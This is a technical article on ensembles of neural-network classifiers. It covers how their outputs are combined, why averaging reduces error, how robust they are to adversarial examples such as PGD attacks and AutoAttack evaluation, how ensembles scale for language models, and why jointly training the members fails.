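# Ensembles of classifiers: accuracy on clean data and robustness to adversarial attack

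## Classifiers, ensembles and adversarial examples

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of classifiers, called its members, with a rule that combines their outputs into a single prediction. Ensembles of neural networks often top the rankings on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) counts an ensemble among the key ingredients of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom.

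Combining networks into an ensemble usually lowers error on ordinary data, since averaging cancels part of the members' individual mistakes. It is much less clear whether an ensemble is harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, because networks trained separately often fail on the same altered input.

### From input to label

A neural classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable constants in those layers are the network's weights. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

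$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. Multiplying every logit by ten therefore does not change the label, but it pushes the largest probability towards 1. This effect makes robustness much harder to measure.

Training usually measures how wrong a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. A training algorithm computes the gradient of this loss, which is its slope with respect to every weight, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the step over many small batches of examples. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the trained network labels correctly.

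### Three ways to combine the members

An ensemble can average its members' logits and then apply softmax, average their probabilities, or take a majority vote over their labels. These methods can give different labels for the same input. Suppose three networks classify a photograph as cat, dog or fox. Networks 1 and 2 produce the same logits, with cat just ahead of fox, while network 3 strongly favors dog.

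| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks 1 and 2, logits (each) | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Networks 1 and 2, probabilities (each) | 49.3% | 6.0% | 44.6% |
| Network 3, logits | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Network 3, probabilities | 0.6% | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| Votes | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Average probability | 33.1% | **35.6%** | 31.3% |
| Average logit | 1.4 | 1.7 | **2.0** |

The vote yields cat, the averaged probabilities yield dog, and the averaged logits yield fox, which no single network ranked first. The numbers are contrived, but they show what each rule rewards. A vote discards confidence altogether. An average of probabilities gives a very confident member a lot of pull. Averaging logits favours a class that no member has ruled out, because it amounts to taking a geometric mean of the members' probabilities:

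$$\bar q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{M} q_i(y \mid x)^{1/M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, $q_i$ is the probability from member $i$, and $Z$ rescales the result so that it sums to one. One tiny factor can make the whole product small, as network 3's 0.6% does for cat in the example. Some papers, such as *ANDHRA Bandersnatch* (2024), leave out the root and just multiply the probabilities, which gives the same winning label.

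The geometric mean has a theoretical justification. Webb and colleagues point out that, of all possible combined distributions, it has the smallest average KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) to the members' own distributions. This property does not directly concern accuracy. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, note that the geometric mean can do better or worse than the plain average of probabilities.

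*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines networks that work on different kinds of input. Averaging the networks' logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging their raw probabilities gave the lowest. Calibrating each network first, by dividing its logits by a constant tuned on held-out data, closed part of the gap, so badly scaled confidence probably explains some of the difference but not all of it.

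In majority voting, a small change in a member's logits usually changes no vote. The result therefore has no useful gradient, so ordinary gradient methods can't train the members jointly through a vote.

### How the members come to differ

Three identical networks are no better than one, so the members of an ensemble must differ. The easiest way to make neural networks differ is to rely on the randomness of training, which starts from random weights and draws batches in random order. Wood and colleagues repeat the textbook observation that random starting weights alone are often enough to make the members' errors partly independent.

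Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others never. Each sample contains, on average, about 63% of the distinct examples. Leaving out the rest can greatly reduce the accuracy of large networks. With four DenseNets (a type of image network) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Webb and colleagues measured an error of 28.4% with bagging and 17.8% when they trained the members independently without it.

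Boosting trains the members of an ensemble in sequence, giving more weight to the examples that one member gets wrong when training the next. Boosted members come to specialise in different parts of the data, whereas bagged or randomly initialised members are more or less interchangeable.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that adding a barely noticeable disturbance to an image could change a network's answer. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples and made one for every network and every image in their study. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a picture that any viewer still sees as a panda but the network labels as something else.

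The disturbance has to point in a particular direction. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Their adversarial changes were more than fifteen times smaller and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Finding such a change is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ of the classifier $f$ as large as possible within a fixed limit:

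$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The attack succeeds if the label of $x+\delta$ is no longer $y$. The altered input must also be a valid image, with every pixel value in range. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of $\delta$ is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that size. Most work on ensembles uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$.

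In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes can fool a classifier. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes very little. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 can move the total by about 96 times the average size of a weight. They argue that deep networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear.

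### Attacks and the gradient

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method is the same as in training, except that the attacker changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. A transfer attack doesn't require this access. The attacker builds an adversarial example against a substitute model and tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of their examples also fooled networks with different settings, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. In an early test on an ensemble, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked twelve averaged digit classifiers as a unit and raised their error to 91.1%.

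The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction. Every value then moves by the step size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any value that exceeds the budget to within it.

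With a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel with value 100 reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. A fifth step would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The attacker often starts from a random point inside the budget and may run the whole search several times. The older fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

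### Adversarial training

The same search can serve the defender. In adversarial training, each round of learning first runs an attack against the network as it currently stands and then updates the weights on the altered inputs, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

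The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$, averaged over the data.

Robustness depends greatly on how thoroughly the inner attack searches. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and one-step adversarial inputs, which reduced its error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found, however, that at larger budgets, networks trained this way withstand the one-step attack but have no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples did produce resistance, but the seven attack steps per update multiplied the computation several times over. It also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

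### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, always with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, 45.8% under twenty steps, and 64.2% under PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy.

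An adversarial example proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input, but a failed search may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore at most the measured accuracy, and may be lower. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

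Gradient masking makes the gap especially wide. It makes a model appear robust because the attack cannot find useful gradients, even though adversarial examples exist. Scaling up the logits is enough to cause it, since large logits can push the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A majority vote always blocks the gradient, but an attacker can search using averaged logits and then test the resulting example on the vote. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obstructed gradients; they broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed signs of the problem, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation still failing on some inputs.

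*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make testing less dependent on the tester's skill. AutoAttack became the standard automatic test. It runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients.

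AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under PGD with a different loss.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it can also overestimate robustness. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, may lower accuracy much further. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that combines predictions from several layers of one network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 62% under AutoAttack and 11% under their own attack, which replaced the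 defence's unusual combination rule with a plain average during the search for adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by 2022, therefore lists for each both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

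## Why averaging several networks lowers error on ordinary data

On clean data, simple algebra gives the exact benefit of averaging for some loss functions. The oldest such result covers single-number predictions scored by squared error.

### What disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby published the result in 1994, and Wood and colleagues build on it. Let $y$ be the target, $q_1, \dots, q_M$ the members' predictions and $\bar q$ their plain average. The error of each member splits into a step from the member to the average and a step from the average to the target:

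$$(q_i - y)^2 = (q_i - \bar q)^2 + 2(q_i - \bar q)(\bar q - y) + (\bar q - y)^2$$

Now average this over the members. The deviations $q_i - \bar q$ sum to zero, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i - \bar q)^2$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss. The right side is the members' average loss minus the ambiguity, which measures how widely the members' predictions spread around their average. The ambiguity cannot be negative, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than the members' average loss.

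Suppose the target is 1 and three networks predict 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.187. The mean prediction is 0.6 and the ambiguity is 0.027. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average error gives 0.16, the squared error of the mean prediction. The gain is small because all three networks predict too low. The theorem also allows a single network to beat the ensemble, as the second does here with a squared error of 0.04.

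More disagreement doesn't always help, either. If the outer two predictions move apart to 1.0 and 0.2, the ambiguity rises by 0.08, quadrupling to 0.107. But the average member loss also rises by 0.08, so the ensemble's loss stays at 0.16. Averaging helps most when the members err on opposite sides of the target. For example, if the target is 1, predictions of 0.8 and 1.2 average to exactly 1.

This theorem holds only for squared loss and a plain average, but Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work.

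### Bias, variance and diversity

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of trained networks. Wood and colleagues extended it to the expected loss over all the networks that training might have produced from different data samples or random starting weights.

For a single network, standard theory splits this expected loss into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the part that no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the network's typical prediction and the best possible one, and variance is the scatter of individual training runs around the typical prediction. For an ensemble, Wood and colleagues proved that

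$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, in expectation over training runs. For squared loss, it is the expected ambiguity.

If all members share one architecture and one training procedure, averaging reduces only variance. The ensemble has the same bias as a single member, so adding more members won't correct errors on the kinds of images that the architecture typically misclassifies. Mixing sufficiently different architectures can also reduce bias.

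The amount of variance that disappears depends on how strongly the members' errors move together. Wood and colleagues compare their result with an older one by Ueda and Nakano (1996), which has a simple consequence. If every member has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of members has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging five networks with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth of a single network's. If each pair of networks has an error correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces the variance only to 60%, and adding more networks can't reduce it below 50%.

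Wood and colleagues enlarged a bagged ensemble of decision trees that predicted Californian house prices. The members' average bias and variance stayed constant, so the whole improvement came from diversity. They also compared ensembles with different members, using networks that classified handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units were much more diverse than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members had less bias and variance. Wood and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to maximise diversity and treat it as one side of a trade-off.

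### From squared loss to cross-entropy

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, and the decomposition carries over to it if the ensemble averages logits. Taking the logarithm of the geometric mean that this rule produces, with its rescaling constant $Z$, gives

$$-\log \bar q_y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(-\log q_{i,y}\big) + \log Z$$

where $q_{i,y}$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct class $y$. The constant $Z$ equals 1 when all members agree exactly and is smaller otherwise. The diversity is therefore $-\log Z$, and it does not depend on which class is correct.

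Averaged probabilities also have a cross-entropy no higher than that of the average member. With this rule, though, the size of the gain depends on the correct class. The three networks that disagreed over a photograph of a cat, dog or fox in the earlier example show the difference:

| Correct class | Average member loss | Loss with averaged logits | Gain | Loss with averaged probabilities | Gain |
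|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.16 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Dog | 1.89 | 1.15 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Fox | 1.56 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.40 |

Averaging the logits, which is equivalent to taking the normalized geometric mean of the probabilities, gains 0.74 whatever the photograph shows. Averaging the probabilities directly gains more than that for a cat or a dog and less for a fox. Wood and colleagues need the geometric mean for their decomposition because its gain doesn't depend on the correct label.

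Averaging can lower the loss without making more labels correct. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the example of networks with random outputs. Averaging these outputs lowers the cross-entropy, but the resulting label is still a random guess.

### Majority votes and shared errors

The error rate is the average of the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Under this loss, an ensemble can do worse than its average member. If three members split two to one between two classes and the majority is right, the vote has a loss of 0 and the members average 1/3. If the majority is wrong, the vote has a loss of 1 and the members average 2/3. Voting helps in the first case and hurts in the second, even though the members disagree to the same extent in both. Wood and colleagues proved that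 for the 0/1 loss, the gap between the members' average error and the ensemble's error always depends on the correct label, whatever rule is used to combine the members.

Voting works very well when the members are usually right and their mistakes are independent. Suppose five members choose between two classes and each is wrong 20% of the time. The vote fails only if at least three of them are wrong together:

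$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

If five classifiers each misclassify 20% of inputs and their errors are independent, their majority vote misclassifies 5.8%. The vote's error remains 20% if all five misclassify the same inputs.

When members share only some of their errors, the vote's error falls between the values for independent and fully shared errors. Suppose all five members misclassify the same tenth of the inputs, and each errs independently on 11.1% of the rest, so that each member's overall error is again 20%. The vote's error is then 11.0%, and even a thousand members could not bring it below 10%. Some patterns of error are worse than complete overlap. If mistakes always occur in exactly three of the five members at once, the vote can fail on a third of all inputs, although each member fails on only a fifth. Voting also increases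 error when independent members are each wrong 60% of the time, since a vote of five is then wrong 68% of the time.

### Why a different random start is enough

Networks that differ only in the randomness of their training make different mistakes, and the reason isn't obvious. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-100. All ten fitted the training set almost perfectly and reached test accuracies close to 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. Since all ten had trained properly, the gain did not come from compensating for a few bad runs.

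Their explanation is that real data have a "multi-view" structure, meaning that several features can each identify a class. Headlights, wheels or windows alone are enough to identify a car. Most photographs of cars show all three, but some lack one or more, such as a front view in which the wheels are hidden.

A simplified version has two classes with two features each. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ indicate class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ indicate class 2. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Many images also contain a faint trace of a feature from the wrong class. For example, a headlight may look a little like a cat's eye.

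Training then runs in two phases:

1. The network quickly learns one feature per class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$. It now classifies 90% of the training images correctly by a wide margin, and these images contribute almost nothing to the gradient from then on.
2. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features. It memorises them individually, using accidental details, and ends with 100% accuracy on the training set but about 90% on new images.

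The random starting weights determine which of the two features the network learns for each class. The chance that ten networks all learn the same feature for a given class is 1 in 512, so together they almost always cover both. When a new image contains only $v_2$, the members that learned $v_2$ provide strong evidence for class 1. The others provide little evidence for or against it, so the average correctly favors class 1.

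Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer networks and a large number of classes $k$, with two features per class. Let $\mu$ be the share of images in which one of the two features is almost absent. With high probability, a single network fits its training set perfectly but has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, because it has learned the wrong feature for about half of those images. An ensemble of independently trained networks has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$, and the number of networks it needs grows very slowly with $k$.

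The theorem assumes data with exactly this structure, so the case for applying it to photographs rests on experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li used heat maps to see which image regions each of the ten ResNet-34s relied on, and found that the networks recognised the same cars by different parts. In another experiment, they used an inner layer of a trained network as the input for new networks and withheld seven eighths of the layer's channels. In one such setting, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while that of ensembles fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This suggests that many different subsets of the channels contain enough information to classify an image, and that an ensemble can combine information that its individual members miss.

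They also tested averaging on data where they expected it to fail. They drew inputs from Gaussian noise or Gaussian mixtures, which have no separate views, and labeled them with another network or a linear rule. Averaging did not consistently help. One type of network scored 92.1% alone and 91.7% as an ensemble. Test accuracy varied more between runs than it did on CIFAR-100, but removing this variance did not reduce the number of mistakes.

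### What distillation reveals about the members

Further evidence comes from knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" instead of the labels. If the teacher is an ensemble, its probabilities reflect even faint traces of features from other classes. To reproduce the probabilities, the student has to learn those features, including ones that ordinary training would have left out.

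A ResNet-34 distilled from the ten-member ensemble reached 73.7% on CIFAR-100, two points higher than with ordinary training. Distillation raised the accuracy of a much wider network, ResNet-28-10, from 81.5% to 83.8%, compared with 84.7% for its ensemble. A single network of the same architecture can therefore represent much of what the ensemble has learned, although ordinary training does not produce such a network. Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging also helped linear models built on fixed random features, but distilling the average into one of those models mostly didn't.

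Students distilled from the same ensemble should each miss fewer features that the others have learned, so averaging them should help less. An ensemble of ResNet-28-10 students gained 1.1 points over a single student, compared with 3.2 points for the original networks. In the idealised theory, each student learns every feature and averaging students gains nothing, so real students evidently still miss some features.

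The theory also covers self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. The student should acquire the teacher's features as well as its own. In the theorem, this halves the student's error to at most $0.26\mu$. Pham, Cho and colleagues reasoned in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) that repeating the process should add more features each time. They trained three generations of students on CIFAR-10, each with the previous generation as its teacher. In a typical run with ResNet-18, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Accuracy rose in every generation in only two of twelve settings.

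They concluded that the multi-view theory may not fully explain self-distillation. They proposed instead that a student ends up in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. But on photographs of house numbers, their first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) even though it sat in a slightly sharper region by both of their measures. The accuracy differences on CIFAR-10 were small, often no larger than the variation between runs.

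Pham and colleagues found that an ensemble of independently trained networks beat an average of a teacher and its successive students. The students' logits became more similar to their teachers' with each generation, which left less disagreement to average out.

Another explanation for the members' disagreement is that the loss, as a function of millions of weights, has many separate low regions, and training runs that begin at different points can end in different ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, cite Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) among those who showed that these separate regions, together with the randomness of training, make the members diverse enough for an ensemble to help. This explanation is compatible with multi-view theory, since networks in different regions may well have learned different features. But many low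 regions are not enough to make averaging effective. The networks trained on Gaussian noise and the students had them too, yet averaging hardly helped the noise-trained networks and helped the students much less than the original networks.

### An ensemble against one larger network

Ten networks take ten times as much compute to train and run as one. Comparing an ensemble with a single member therefore favors the ensemble, and a fairer comparison is with a larger single network.

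Abe and colleagues compared an average of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth, on CIFAR-10. They matched the two on performance rather than size or computation, and both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) of 0.084. The two largely improved on a single ResNet-18 for the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their image-by-image gains. For this score, the ensemble's gain over its average member is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. The small networks therefore disagree mostly on images where a larger network would also do better.

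The same result held on data that differ somewhat from the training set, such as pictures of the same ten classes from another source. A network's accuracy on such data closely tracks its accuracy on the original test set, and ensembles followed the same relationship as single networks, even when they mixed architectures. An ensemble therefore does better than its members on the shifted data, but no better than a single network that matches its accuracy on the original test set. These tests used natural shifts and random corruptions such as blur, so they don't show how ensembles perform under adversarial attack.

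The choice between an ensemble and a larger network then depends on their size and how hard they are to train. Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble is a simple and reliable way to improve on an existing model, while training a single network to match it can be difficult. In Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-100 results, an ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2 networks reached 81.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 81.5% of one ResNet-28-10. The ResNet-28-10 is five times as wide, and the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so it has about 25 times the weights of one small network and about 2.5 times those of the whole ensemble. The wide network did not benefit from having all its weights trained together, and Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar lack of benefit when they trained several networks on a common loss.

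### Language models and the supply of data

For language models, how an ensemble compares with a single larger model depends heavily on whether there is enough text to train the larger model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares the two at equal training compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Training four models therefore takes about as much compute as training one model with twice the parameters on twice as many tokens as each of the four. Most ensembles in the study had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

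Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, removed that advantage. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. Repeating the text too often, or using too large a model, eventually made the loss on new text rise. A much stronger penalty on large weights, up to 30 times the usual setting, solved this problem, and the loss then decreased steadily with the number of parameters $N$ (in billions):

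$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

According to this fit, a single model cannot get below 3.43 however large it becomes. Kim and colleagues made similar fits for ensembles with averaged logits:

| Training method on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual weight penalty | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong penalty | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
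| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

All values except the first are extrapolations. However, the main comparison does not require an infinite ensemble, because three models of 300 million parameters reached a loss below 3.43. The members do have to be reasonably large, since ensembles of 150-million-parameter models levelled off at a higher loss than the single-model limit.

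The ensemble did best when its members were trained with more passes through the text and a weaker weight penalty than was best for a single model, even though each member then overfitted more. In terms of the decomposition, the members' diversity rose by more than their average loss. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted members may learn more distinct views of the data, in line with multi-view theory.

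Ensembling improved accuracy as well as loss. Kim and colleagues further trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens of such text, with the settings from earlier work, reached 39.2%.

Unlimited computation is an idealisation, and *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) estimates when an ensemble becomes worthwhile on a finite budget. With $U$ tokens of text, training at least two models is the best use of any compute budget above about

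$$C_2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^4 \times U^{1.9}$$

With 100 million tokens of training text, a second model becomes worthwhile at about $2 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and a third at roughly three and a half times that. Beyond that point, the best number of models grows in proportion to the additional compute. The best model size and number of passes through the text level off, because raising them further would lead to overfitting. Doubling the amount of text raises the threshold for a second model almost fourfold, so an ensemble is mainly useful when compute is plentiful compared with data.

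Such thresholds also depend on which alternatives are compared. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) examines a simplified mathematical model of training on repeated data. When network width was limited to 256, widening the network worked better on small budgets and ensembling worked better on large ones. When the limit was raised to 4,096 and ensembles could have at most 32 members, the widest single network beat ensembles of width-256 networks even on large budgets.

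An ensemble has to run every member for each prediction, but distillation can remove most of this computation. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model, the same size as each member, on a mixture of this text and the original data. The best single model trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had 3.32. The new model reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the computation per prediction.

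## What happens when the members are trained together

The ensembles described so far consist of networks trained separately, each on its own loss. Because an average of logits is differentiable, a training algorithm can instead minimise the loss of the combined prediction directly, as if the ensemble were one large network with several branches. With most modern networks, this produces a worse ensemble than separate training, even though it optimises the prediction that is used in practice.

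### Two losses and the range between them

Independent training minimises the average of the members' cross-entropies, where $q_{i,y}$ is again the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct class:

$$L_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(-\log q_{i,y}\big)$$

End-to-end joint training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined prediction. If the ensemble averages the members' logit vectors $z_i$, this loss is

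$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log \bar q_y, \qquad \bar q = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\Big)$$

By the ambiguity decomposition, the two losses differ by exactly the diversity $D = L_{\text{ind}} - L_{\text{joint}}$. Webb and colleagues mixed them with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{ind}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{joint}} = L_{\text{ind}} - \lambda D$$

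Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives independent training and $\lambda = 1$ gives fully joint training. The form on the right shows that joint training is independent training with a bonus for diversity. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), use the same mixture for other losses and for averaged probabilities, with $\beta$ instead of $\lambda$.

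The bonus's weight, $\lambda$, cannot exceed 1. If one member's logits rise and another's fall by the same amount, their average does not change, but $L_{\text{ind}}$ and $D$ grow equally. With $\lambda$ above 1, widening this gap would lower the mixed loss without limit, even though the ensemble's prediction stayed the same. Jeffares and colleagues proved that this happens for almost any loss.

The gradients of the two losses also differ. With respect to member $i$'s logit for class $k$, they are

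$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ind}}}{\partial z_{i,k}} = \frac{q_{i,k} - t_k}{M}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{joint}}}{\partial z_{i,k}} = \frac{\bar q_k - t_k}{M}$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Independent training corrects each member according to its own error. Joint training with averaged logits gives every member the same correction, based on the error of the ensemble, so a member that is badly wrong hardly changes if the ensemble is right.

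### A success that was independent training in effect

Dutt, Pellerin and Quénot (2017), in *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks*, reported what looked like a clear success for joint training. They trained a model with four DenseNet branches on CIFAR-100 and compared several points at which to take the average during training. At test time they always averaged the logits.

| What the training averages | Mean error of one branch | Error of the ensemble |
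|---|---|---|
| Logits | 74.4% | 22.55% |
| Log-probabilities | 22.3% | **17.61%** |
| The branches' losses | 22.8% | 18.21% |
| Nothing (four separate runs) | 23.1% | 18.42% |
| One network of about equal total size | | 20.0% |

Averaging log-probabilities beat both the separately trained networks and the single large one, while averaging logits did worse than the single network. This is odd because a network's log-probabilities are its logits minus a constant, so both averages give the same label at test time.

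Webb and colleagues found the reason in the published code. The code computed the average log-probability for each class $k$,

$$a_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log q_{i,k}$$

and passed the result to a standard function that returns $-a_y$ as the loss. That function expects the logarithms of probabilities that sum to one. The exponentials of these averages sum to $Z$, which is less than one whenever the members disagree, and the code did not rescale them. The loss was therefore

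$$-a_y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(-\log q_{i,y}\big) = L_{\text{ind}}$$

which is the average of the members' own losses. No term links one member to another. Rescaling would have added $\log Z$ and turned the loss into $L_{\text{joint}}$, the same loss as in the run that averaged logits and ended at 22.55%. For the earlier photograph of a cat, the code would have computed a loss of 2.16, whereas the loss of the combined prediction is 1.42.

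The apparent gain from joint training thus came from training the members independently. It is unclear why the ensemble reached an error of 17.61% when four separate runs reached 18.42%. Dutt and colleagues repeated the 17.61% experiment ten times and got errors between 17.37% and 17.81%, so random variation probably does not explain the whole gap. They thought the coupling made the branches learn complementary features. But the branches were also better individually, with an error of 22.3% against 23.1%, which suggests a cause that acts on each network separately.

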